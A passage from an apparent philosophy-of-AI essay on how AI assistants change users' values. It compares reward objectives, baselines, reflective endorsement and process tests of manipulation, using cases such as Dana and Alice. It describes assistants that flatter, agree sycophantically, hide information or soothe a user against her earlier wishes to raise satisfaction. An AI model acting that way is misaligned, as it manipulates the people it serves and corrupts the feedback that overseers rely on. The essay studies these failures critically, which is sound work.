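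| Natural shifts reward | High ratings by the values he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time ratings, without altering how he would have changed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | A high rating for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | High ratings from one version of him that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
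| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable version of him rates below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

### Objectives that use the baseline

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all refer to what would happen without the AI.

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the values the person would have had by then without the AI. If a friend would have talked Bob out of his belief by the fifth step, the system starts using the sceptical Bob's ratings then, and the lock-in ends. However, the baseline only determines whose values are used for scoring, and doesn't limit what the system does to the actual person. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet without the AI, so the system keeps scoring its actions by that ambition even while it makes the real Derek miserable. If Dana would have remained a devoted daughter without the AI, her assistant could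 keep urging her to drive over every night because of the values she would have had, even though the real Dana is exhausted.

Constrained real-time reward solves this problem by letting the system pursue high ratings only if the probabilities of the person's possible paths stay exactly as they would have been without it. This protects Derek, but it rules out even a tiny shift, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing. Dana's assistant could perhaps still fill in her tax forms, but it could hardly discuss her father, since any conversation worth having might affect what she thinks about him.

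ParetoUD allows influence if nobody loses by it. Let U_θ(π) be the total rating that the version of the person with cognitive state θ would give to policy π. The rule requires

U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,

where "reachable" means that at least one policy could bring that version about. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues describe the requirement as a generalisation of a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, on which a nudge is acceptable if the person would call it beneficial both before and after.

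The rule does permit some persuasion. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. Each later Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may argue for either one. Such agreement is probably rare. By the natural Bob's ratings, each exposure is 110 points worse than inaction, and his objection is enough to rule it out, even though the converted Bob would gain 200. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect the rule to often recommend inaction in real settings. It would probably do so for Dana, whose earlier and later selves disagree about whether she should have help with cutting back.

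Oddly, the rule also gives a veto to reachable versions of the user whom only the AI could create. The believing Bob might block a lesson in checking sources that the actual Bob would welcome, even though the believing Bob will never exist unless the system converts him. A more persuasive assistant can reach more versions of its user, so the rule permits it to do less. That may be sensible caution about a persuasive machine, but whether a harmless lesson is allowed then depends on what else the machine could have done.

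Requiring unanimous approval can still allow a bad method. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. An assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. They acknowledge that people in their framework can express preferences about influence only indirectly, by rating what the system does, and suggest letting people rate changes in themselves as well. Without that, Charlie can't directly object to being made anxious as a way of improving his habit.

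### Limiting how far and how fast

If any departure from the baseline is too strict a test, one could allow small ones. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on "how much a system is allowed to shift a person's preferences" and on how quickly, alongside other requirements, such as not making a person's factual errors worse. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under the baseline. They require that

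Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is meant to limit its speed.

The idea is sensible, but the formulas don't quite express it. Suppose we measure Dana's view by how many evenings a week she thinks she owes her father. Without the assistant, the number would stay at seven. With it, the number falls by one a month and reaches one after six months. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 21. If δ is 2, the assistant breaks the limit in the third month, although Dana's view never moved by more than one evening in a month. A sudden fall of two evenings in the first month would have passed. This happens because δ caps the distance from the baseline, while a speed limit would cap how much that distance grows each month. The budget has a similar fault. A single lasting drop of one evening uses up one unit every month,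 so the budget eventually runs out even if nothing else changes.

Using expected preferences can also hide large changes. If Dana would have settled on four evenings without the assistant, and the assistant is equally likely to talk her into seven or one, the average is still four and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of the different outcomes, not only their average.

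These faults look repairable, and Kanwal and Tran offer the mathematics as a starting point. Choosing the numbers is harder, and they leave that open, along with how to measure distance. Even full information about Dana's life without the assistant wouldn't settle whether it may shift her by one evening or by three. That depends on how much influence is acceptable and perhaps on what the influence is for.

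### Ordinary life as a standard

Advertisers, relatives and accidents shape a person's values even without an AI. Dana might have spent the same evenings watching videos by a man who sells courses on cutting off "toxic" parents. Her brother might have pressed her to do more so that he could do less. Values formed this way have no special authority just because no AI was involved. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when a person's existing path contains structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

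A defender can reply that the baseline is meant to restrain one unusually powerful influence, not to describe a good life, and that an assistant with a billion users shouldn't steer them merely because their other influences are poor. It would still be strange to praise the assistant for leaving someone to the man with the courses when a few honest questions might have helped. The reply gives a reason to be careful about departing from the baseline, but it doesn't make the values people would have reached without the AI any better.

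A related objection is that this baseline makes improvement count as a fault. The man who lost his contempt for gay people departed from his baseline, and so does a pupil who learns from an AI tutor to care about evidence. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. One answer is a more demanding baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. The pupil then no longer departs from the baseline, because a good tutor would also have taught them to care about evidence. But choosing a good tutor for the comparison, rather than a dogmatic one, requires a view about which values pupils should end up with.

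What counts as "doing nothing" is also unclear. Researchers who study how social media feeds amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommender systems and having no platform at all, and they still dispute which comparison is best. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Dana's baseline could be a life with no assistant, or with one that helps only with forms. Inaction is no easier to define within a conversation. If she writes at midnight that she is a bad daughter, a blank reply could affect her more than most answers would. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, which is reasonable but leaves open which comparison to make.

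### The same numbers for corruption and education

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is too tired to want it.

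Diana's case differs from Bob's only in its story; the ratings and the effects of each action are the same. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone. Many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that this could be paternalistic. If the right answers do differ, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right. Under all three objectives that use the baseline, the trainer does not nudge Diana.

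One could object that the model omits relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could put everything relevant into a person's ratings. The objection also helps to show that the baseline leaves out the quality of Bob's new views, including whether the theories are true, and the process that changed Diana, including whether the trainer encouraged or shamed her. These facts could settle how to judge each change, but they don't affect how far Bob or Diana has moved from an undisturbed path.

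### When everyone has an assistant

The baseline becomes harder to interpret as more people use AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant and people also influence their neighbours. Leaving out chance and what people learn from experience, a person's value V changes at each step by

w (N − V) + α (M − V),

where N is the average value among the person's neighbours, M is the assistant's picture of the person, which it forms from their past, and w and α are the strengths of the two influences.

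Suppose the two strengths are equal and Dana's assistant never updates its first-week view that she owes seven evenings. Her friends and relatives think three is about right. Dana settles halfway, at five. Without her assistant she would have settled at three, so its influence is two evenings. Now suppose her friends and relatives have assistants too, which hold their average at four. Dana settles at five and a half, and without her own assistant she would settle at four. The measured influence has fallen to one and a half evenings, although she is two and a half away from where she would be if nobody had an assistant, because the baseline now includes one evening of AI influence.

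A defender could distinguish two comparisons that both make sense in principle. Comparing Dana with how she would have been without her assistant shows what that assistant did, while comparing her with how she would have been if nobody had an assistant shows what AI did. The second comparison would reveal whether Dana and everyone she might ask for advice had drifted together, but it requires a guess about a society that no longer exists. The first is more practical, though nobody can observe Dana without the assistant, so researchers have to estimate her path from people who resemble her.

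### What the baseline says about Dana

Suppose we somehow knew that without an assistant, Dana would have kept visiting every evening. We could then attribute her new view to the assistant in both version A and version B. The distance from the baseline could be the same in both, although in one she spent weeks arguing with her brother and her friends, and in the other she heard only agreement. It would also be the same whether her father was thriving with his carer or lonely and ill.

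Suppose that, without the assistant, her brother would have persuaded her to cut back at the same time. Her path is then the same with or without the assistant, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition the assistant had no influence on her. Yet in version B the assistant called her father toxic, and her brother never made his case. So even as a test of attribution, the baseline can miss a cause when another would have had the same effect.

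It is still useful to know what caused the change. If Dana would have cut back on visits because of her new job even without the assistant, someone worried about her father should talk to her about the job, since changing the assistant would achieve little. If she would have kept visiting, the people who built the assistant should explain its effect on her, and they may have a good explanation. Neither answer settles whether Dana has reason to be glad that she differs from the daughter she would have been, and she may have her own opinion about that.

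## Judging the change by whether the person endorses it on reflection

Many people would let Dana settle the question herself. She knows what the evenings with her father were like and what she gave up for them, and she has to live with whatever she decides she owes him. If she still approves of the change after thinking it over calmly, knowing the facts, it seems arrogant for a relative, a researcher or a software company to tell her that her new values aren't really hers.

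Judging a change by whether the person endorses it on reflection also avoids some problems with judging by content or by the baseline. Nobody else needs a theory of what daughters owe their fathers, and nobody has to guess how Dana would have lived without the assistant. A large move away from the baseline can still count as an improvement, since the man who lost his contempt for gay people can look back and be glad. Anthropic uses the same idea in its guidance for its Claude models, which refers to what users would endorse on reflection.

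The person's approval has to come from informed, unhurried thought. A good rating at the end of a session is poor evidence of such approval, because users tend to give higher ratings to conversations that disempower them.

### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of approval in a 1971 paper on free will. People have desires, such as wanting to stay home tonight, and they also have desires about those desires, such as wishing they didn't want to stay home. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, recalls Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts who both crave the drug, though one rejects the craving and the other approves of it. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) says more generally that when people notice what they are feeling, they may want to remain the sort of person who feels it or want to be different.

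Suppose Dana still feels an urge to go to her father's flat on Tuesday evenings and wishes it would stop. On Frankfurt's account, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the urge is in a sense not her own. If she instead feels relief on Tuesdays and is ashamed of it, the relief is not her own in the same sense.

A person can also approve of a desire that would have moved them even without their approval. The philosopher Scanlon explains that for Frankfurt even the willing addict lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. Dana's approval in version B may make as little difference. After the assistant has agreed with her for eight months, she might keep thinking that a weekend visit is enough even if she came to dislike thinking so.

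Frankfurt's account also leaves open where the approval came from. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later considered which higher-order desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Other philosophers required a person's desires, standards and principles to fit together. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) objects that brainwashers could produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that the victim might then build a whole life around them.

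### Whether she would have resisted

Christman's remedy is to consider how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions, which amount to this for Dana:

- She did not resist the development of her new view while she was paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
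- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's standard of rationality is low, requiring only that people's beliefs not openly contradict one another and that their preferences not be circular. Christman thinks a stricter standard, on which a desire counts as someone's own only if there are objectively good reasons for it, would lose touch with what real people decide for themselves. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, calls the addition of personal history a crucial advance on Frankfurt and discusses Christman's later requirement of "non-alienation", which means roughly that people should not feel estranged from a value when they consider how they came to have it.

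Dana passes easily in version A. She watched her view change, argued about it with her brother and her friends, and accepted the result. She didn't resist in version B either, but she might have if she had noticed in the second month that she had picked up the word "toxic" from the assistant. So the conditions may well distinguish between the two versions.

They do so only if we can say what Dana would have done and what counts as inhibiting reflection. Hypnosis clearly inhibits it. Constant agreement is harder to classify, because Dana could have stopped to think on any evening but had less and less reason to. Christman allows that some people may need therapy before they can examine their motives. Dana may need someone's help too, and by the fifth month she asks only the assistant.

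Mele also objects that Christman's conditions, as written, require the person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. Someone could meet that requirement and still be reasoning badly about the desire now. Christman later told Mele that the theory should also require rationality in the present, which Mele calls a promising step.

### What an ideal Dana would want

The actual Dana may be tired, misinformed or under the assistant's influence, so one could instead ask what an idealized version of her would advise. Ideal-adviser theories, such as Peter Railton's, hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want. The ideal Dana's advice would take account of the actual Dana's limits. She might cope happily with seven evenings a week herself and still advise the actual Dana, who can't, to do less.

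Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal for advanced AI in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their extrapolated wishes agreed. Carroll and colleagues classify this as a "privileged reward", an objective in which the designer picks one version of a person as the correct judge. They see nothing wrong with the objective if the designer picks well, but picking is a moral choice. The chosen version may also be one the person could never become.

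The conditions for ideal reflection usually include full information, rational thought, enough time and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Dana might trust what she felt one evening in her father's kitchen over anything she works out on a quiet Sunday. A test that counted only her Sunday conclusions would overrule her on how to reflect, even though the test is meant to respect her authority.

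In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that idealised reflection may have many endpoints. One ideal Dana might start by spending a year reading about the history of family duty, and another by working on a hospice ward. Even with all the time and information they want, they may end up disagreeing about Tuesdays. There may be no further fact about which of them is the real Dana. If so, the actual Dana can't simply discover what she would endorse. She has to decide, at least partly, which kind of reflection to trust, using the values she has at the time.

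This weakens the ideal version of the test without making it useless, because nearly every route of informed reflection would correct a factual mistake, such as Dana's about her father's unanswered calls. But some routes might lead her to her old view of how many evenings she owes him and others to her new one, whichever version of the eight months she lived through.

### When the judge has changed too

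Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. It is already unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. Suppose also that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that in training it learnt that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. It then ignores her original wishes and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified and called it manipulation.

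The final Alice is sincere, and she may have thought about the change for a whole weekend. But her endorsement has the same bootstrapping problem, because the assistant altered the values she uses to judge it.

It is reasonable to ask people at the end, because they have usually learnt something by then and they know how things turned out. But a system that aims for the final person's approval has, in Carroll and colleagues' phrase, "carte blanche" to influence them. With real-time reward, converting Bob to conspiracy theories gave the system a higher total reward only over three steps or more. If only the final Bob's ratings count, converting him gives a higher reward after one step, because the converted Bob's +100 is more than the natural Bob's +10 and the original Bob's −100 is not counted.

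Training chatbots on human feedback usually works similarly, since people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this may teach a model to win the comparison by any available means, including flattering people, sounding authoritative and hiding information.

Kanwal and Tran make later approval one of their requirements for an aligned system. Let τ be the whole history of a person's dealings with an assistant, and θ_T the person's preferences at the final time T. They write D(τ; θ_T) for the person's dissatisfaction with that history, judged by those final preferences, and they require roughly that

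D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is how much dissatisfaction to tolerate. D is high if the person would prefer some readily available change to the history, and low if they stably endorse what happened.

The final Alice has no complaints, so the assistant that soothed her meets the requirement. The requirement may even favour the wrong version of Dana. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and accept scores up to 2. In version A, Dana has heard the case for carrying on and still feels its force. She thinks she decided correctly but wishes she had kept visiting through her father's bad winter, so she scores 3 and version A fails. In version B, the assistant has talked her out of every regret, so she scores 0 and version B passes.

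Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this requirement alone. Their rule against worsening factual errors would count against the assistant in version B if "toxic" is false, but it doesn't extend to moral disagreement. Another requirement limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, but an assistant could meet it by dissolving the commitment, as Alice's assistant did. They also mention measuring endorsement over a period, or adding up regrets along the way. That would help if the period began early enough to include Dana's first doubts. In version B, a period covering only the last two months would begin after her doubts had stopped.

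Jon Elster discusses this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unintentionally adjust them to fit what they can get. If Dana's new job makes evening visits impossible, she may conclude that she never owed them, because that hurts less than falling short. Her original devotion could be adaptive too, if she learnt to think of nightly care as a daughter's privilege when nobody else was going to do it. Elster distinguishes such cases from deliberately working on one's character in order to want different things.

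Mele sharpened the problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after long reflection, she values her work above almost everything. Beth is just as gifted but more easy-going, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. When Beth reflects, she finds that she wholeheartedly wants to work all day. Introspection could reveal no difference between the two women, so any test based only on their present states of mind must have the same result for both. Yet most people think that Ann's devotion is her own and that the dean imposed Beth's.

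People whose values have changed may still be able to judge the change. A man who has stopped drinking is glad of it partly because he no longer thinks as he did when he drank, and we don't usually take his gladness as a sign of manipulation. A useful test has to accept his approval without accepting Beth's. The obvious options are to ask the person at a different time, give them more information, separate them from the influence, or require their earlier and later selves to agree.

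### Asking before the change

If Dana gives her approval before the assistant can have influenced her, then at least the assistant didn't cause it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes something like this for systems that recommend films or music. A system that understood how a recommendation would change someone's preferences could ask for consent before showing it. The paper compares this with film ratings, although those warn viewers about a film's content rather than its effects on them.

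They argue that without knowing a user's meta-preferences, a system can't tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence. A person can enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have preferences about what to like in the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a system that never suggested any would keep this person stuck with the dislike. If Dana began by wishing she felt less guilty about her father, an assistant that helped her feel less guilty gave her something she already wanted.

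People asked in advance whether they would endorse a change may not know enough to answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what they could not have learnt beforehand and also change what they care about. People who don't yet know what being a parent is like, and whose priorities will change once they do, can't decide whether to have a child by imagining how much they will value it. Critics reply that people can learn a good deal from those who already have children. Talking to a chatbot is less dramatic than becoming a parent, but when Dana starts, she may not know what it is like to have a free evening, or to see her father get on well with someone else.

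Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to discover what it is like to have them and who they will become. For the same reason, Dana could approve of talking honestly about her family for eight months without approving of any conclusion in advance.

Advance approval can also lock people into their first views, as it would the version of Bob who starts out believing conspiracy theories. Alice tried to bind her later self with her first request, and most people would want the assistant to take that request seriously. They might feel differently if she had asked the assistant to refuse any future request to see her sister.

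If someone asked Dana in the first week whether she wanted to end up thinking that she owes her father only a weekend visit, she would probably say no. That answer would count against version A as much as version B.

She might answer differently about the method. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their preferences form, and think these matter even when people like the result. Many people are content to change through learning but dislike the idea of changing through subliminal messages. Early Dana could have said whether she wanted an assistant that gave her both sides and sent her to argue with her brother, or one that took her side every evening and made her brother seem unnecessary. She would very likely have accepted the first and refused the second, and that answer does separate version A from version B.

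Dana's say over the method also has limits. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could deliberately change a user's meta-preferences, and then change everything else with the user's permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but don't know how easy it would be to shift them. Asking for consent also works best when there is something definite to consent to, like a film. Dana lost her sense of duty gradually, over many evenings of conversation. On most of those evenings, a warning that the next reply might change her values would have been true but wouldn't have helped her.

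### Asking while the change is under way

Callard doubts that people could ever acquire values by endorsing them. Suppose Dana values duty to her father, fairness and her own rest. If she asks whether duty is worth valuing, the fact that she already values it biases her answer. She could instead ask whether someone who valued only fairness and rest should also value duty, but the answer would be about an imaginary person, because she values duty too. Or she could conclude that duty fits badly with her other values. She would then think she ought to stop valuing it, but she might go on valuing it for years.

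Working on oneself seems to lead to a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Dana's new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued. If it doesn't, it came from luck or some outside influence and isn't her own doing. By this reasoning, any real change in Dana's values would be as foreign to her as Beth's change is to Beth.

Callard's solution is aspiration. People who come to love classical music usually begin with an inkling that it has something to offer. They listen, take classes and imitate people who hear more in it, though they can't say exactly what they are after. Years later, they can say that this was what they wanted all along. During the change, an aspiring person borrows standards from the later self she is trying to become, rather than handing her own down to that self, and judges her efforts by a value she only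 half understands.

On this account, if Dana can't at first see the point of guarding her own time, she isn't yet in a position to reject it, and a learner should expect some approval to come later. Callard also says that aspirants need help from teachers and friends. Unlike a patient, who can leave the medical knowledge to the doctor, an aspirant has to come to see the value for herself, and she relies on others less over time, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

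In version A, Dana did much of her thinking in arguments that the assistant took no part in, and she could have continued without it. In version B, she came to rely on the assistant more heavily, and she was complaining about her day rather than trying to learn anything. Asking her every month who else she had talked to would have shown the difference by the spring.

Callard wants to explain how people can create new values in themselves, but effort alone doesn't rule out corruption. A recruit to a sect may also work hard at a value he only dimly understands, admire those who have more of it, and look forward to the person he will become. Asking too often whether we endorse a change can also do harm. Frankfurt warns that habitually dividing ourselves into observer and observed threatens our well-being, because it impairs our capacity for untroubled spontaneity. If Dana had to approve each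 shift in her feelings about her father, she might never again just enjoy an evening with him.

### Telling her how it happened

After the eight months, someone could show Dana what happened and ask her again whether she endorses the change. Christman discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Robert Young, under which people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning how they came to have it. In version A, Dana would reread the conversations and find arguments she remembers having, including some she lost. She would probably be a little embarrassed but otherwise unmoved.

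In version B she would find some two hundred evenings of agreement and see where she got the word "toxic". It might shake her more to learn that the same assistant had praised Ruben just as warmly for moving in the opposite direction, since this suggests its support had little to do with her father. Many people in her position would start to doubt, so disclosure is a good test in ordinary cases.

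This test fails in the worst cases. Christman's objection to Young is that conditioning can be so strong that the victim still identifies with a desire even after learning its source. Beth, for example, might read the dean's file and be grateful. Ashton and Franklin likewise side with those who think manipulation need not be hidden, since it can affect people who know how it works. If Dana rereads everything in version B and is still glad, her gladness alone doesn't show whether she was right about her father from the start or learned over the eight months to read the transcripts as the record of a friend standing by her.

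Nobody rereads eight months of chat, so Dana would need a summary, and if the assistant wrote it, the assistant could flatter her again. Ashton and Franklin suggest a modest alternative: a system shows users its guesses about what they like and lets them correct it. Someone who has watched a few musicals from the 1970s can reply that this was a passing mood. An assistant could similarly tell Dana that she seems to think she owes her father less than she thought in October, and ask if that is right. She could then at least notice that something had changed.

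### Time away from the assistant

Dana could also stop using the assistant for a month and then see whether she still approves of the change. By then the mood of the last session would have passed, and she would have gone without the assistant's regular reassurance. If her new view depended on hearing every evening that she was right, it should start to fade. In version A it should last, because her own reasons support it.

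The result depends on how Dana spends the month. Christman notes that people who have been brainwashed severely enough will keep developing their lives along the same lines if nobody interferes. In version B, Dana has stopped asking her friends for advice, and her evenings are free. If she spends the month alone, she may well come back with the same opinion. If she spends it talking to her father, his doctor and her brother, she will hear what the assistant left out, although her brother has his own reasons for wanting her to do more. Alice could give up her assistant for a year and stay content, unless her health got worse or someone brought it up.

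A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with a history like version A would still approve after the month, and 50% of people with a history like version B. If Dana still approves, that favours version A by only 1.8 to 1, but if she no longer does, it favours version B by 5 to 1. Companies that want to show their assistants are harmless would presumably prefer to report passed tests.

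### Agreement between earlier and later selves

Finally, one could avoid letting either Dana judge alone. ParetoUD applies this strictly by giving every reachable version of a person a veto. The veto protects Alice from the soothing assistant, because the original Alice objects, but it would also block the change in version A.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise instead of a veto. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short statement of this view, grew out of Pettigrew's long uncertainty about whether to adopt a child. People deciding whether to become parents or to emigrate often know that the choice will change their values. Pettigrew suggests that they think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, and decide on behalf of all of them. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may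 deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. On this view, it can be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting one.

Suppose Dana's earlier self rates nightly care at 10 and weekend visits at 2, while her later self rates them at 3 and 9. If the earlier self has weight w and the later self 1 − w, nightly care scores 3 + 7w and weekend visits score 9 − 7w. Nightly care wins if w is above 3/7, or about 43%. Pettigrew says that duties to one's other selves leave a lot of room in setting the weights, so the method can support either answer. It also isn't clear that Dana owes her earlier self any gratitude, since her earlier self drove over every evening for her father's sake.

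Pettigrew asks how to choose when one can see a change coming, but Dana never faced such a choice. The compromise is a flawed test of what happened to her because the ratings could be identical in versions A and B. It also gives weight to the later self's ratings even when an assistant produced that self by flattery, and a more effective assistant could produce a later self with stronger opinions.

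Asking the earlier and later Dana about the method is more useful than asking them about the result. In version A, the earlier Dana would have accepted the questions and the arguments, and the later Dana, who has been through them, still does. In version B, the earlier Dana would probably have refused an assistant that agreed with everything and took the place of her friends. The later Dana may not mind, but her earlier refusal still counts because the assistant had not yet influenced her. This test separates the versions more reliably than disclosure or a month away, since version B could pass either of those.

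The test still depends on what Dana happened to want. Christman remarks that for any process we might think destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. If Dana had been exhausted enough in the first week to ask for an assistant that would always take her side, both Danas could approve of everything that happened in version B, even though nobody had presented her father's case.

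## Judging the change by how it came about

Even if Dana's earlier and later selves both approved of version B, someone could still object that for eight months nobody put her father's case to her. This objection is about the process, so it stands whether or not a weekend visit is enough.

Ammann calls a change "legitimate" if it came about in an acceptable way. The word comes from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. A government can win a fair election and still pass a foolish law. Ammann prefers to judge the procedure because when people's values change, so do the standards by which they would judge the result.

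### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann's main examples are three people who don't care for jazz at first and end up loving it. Daniel dozes off at a concert with a friend but suspects that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he enjoys the music as his friend does, which makes him an aspirant in Callard's sense. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

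All three now love jazz, so the value itself can't explain why Elsa's change is disturbing and Daniel's isn't. Ammann argues that the two cases differ because Daniel determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult then took this control away by exploiting her psychology. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

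Finley is the hard case, and Ammann finds their change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, and they could have closed the app. But they weren't looking for jazz, and the platform chose the videos largely for commercial reasons. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder for people to notice how they are changing and reverse it.

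Most long-term users of an assistant probably resemble Finley more than Daniel or Elsa. Dana opened her assistant to complain about an evening or get help with a form, and wasn't planning to revise her idea of duty. An assistant can do better than a video feed because it can give reasons and she can argue with it, but it can also do worse because it responds to what she has just said about her father and remembers it the next day.

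Ammann's account also has a gap when the assistant is sycophantic. If Dana had written one evening in version B that she was being unfair to her father, the assistant would probably have agreed with that too. She could have reversed the process with a single sentence, so in one sense she had plenty of control. But she had no reason to reverse it, since nobody she talked to mentioned one. A process criterion therefore also has to consider what kind of influence reaches her, because control over a change does little good if she never hears what might be wrong with it.

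### Persuasion and manipulation

The usual model of acceptable influence is rational persuasion. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), its goals are transparent, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation is harder to define, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

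The influential account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Concealment is essential in this view because people who know about an influence can weigh it like anything else, so the decision remains theirs. Dana could read every reply in version B, but on this account the pattern was hidden, because she couldn't easily see that the assistant would have agreed with almost anything she said.

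Critics point to guilt trips and nagging, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. Susser and his co-authors answer that an open guilt trip is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that if she could have resisted but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. That may be the right way to use the word "manipulative", but it doesn't make the guilt trip a good way to change someone's values.

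On the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account, to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. This doesn't require concealment. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure, arguing that it also works by inducing a mistake, that of acting against one's own better judgement. If Dana's brother nags her into taking on Sundays as well, while she still thinks she shouldn't, then on Noggle's later account he has manipulated her, even though she has no false beliefs.

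Noggle's ideals fit version B well in some respects. If "toxic" is false, the assistant helped give Dana a false belief, and it certainly fixed her attention on her father's faults. Her guilt is harder to classify. The assistant talked her out of it, and whether that was a mistake or a kindness depends on whether she owes him nightly care. Classifying that influence requires knowing something about what daughters owe their fathers, so a process criterion that relies on appropriate emotions can't fully avoid judging the content.

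In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar give only a sufficient condition for manipulation, which is that an influence undermines someone's power to choose among their options in ways that advance their goals. It might do this by exploiting emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. Concealment can help, as when a casino has no visible clocks, but they think many weaknesses can be exploited just as well in the open. If the assistant in version B exploited Dana's tiredness and her wish for approval, it could have manipulated her even with an on-screen notice that it tends to agree with users.

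### Influence that nobody intended

Many definitions also require the manipulator to have a purpose. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation as strategic, covert and directed at the manipulator's "predefined goals". Its examples include gaining trust through excessive catering to the user. Dana's assistant catered to her a great deal in version B, but nothing suggests that it had a goal concerning her father. A definition that requires such a goal might therefore not count the assistant's influence as manipulation, even though it changed her life.

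The Stanford entry discusses an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. It could settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. One could also take an intermediate position and say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care.

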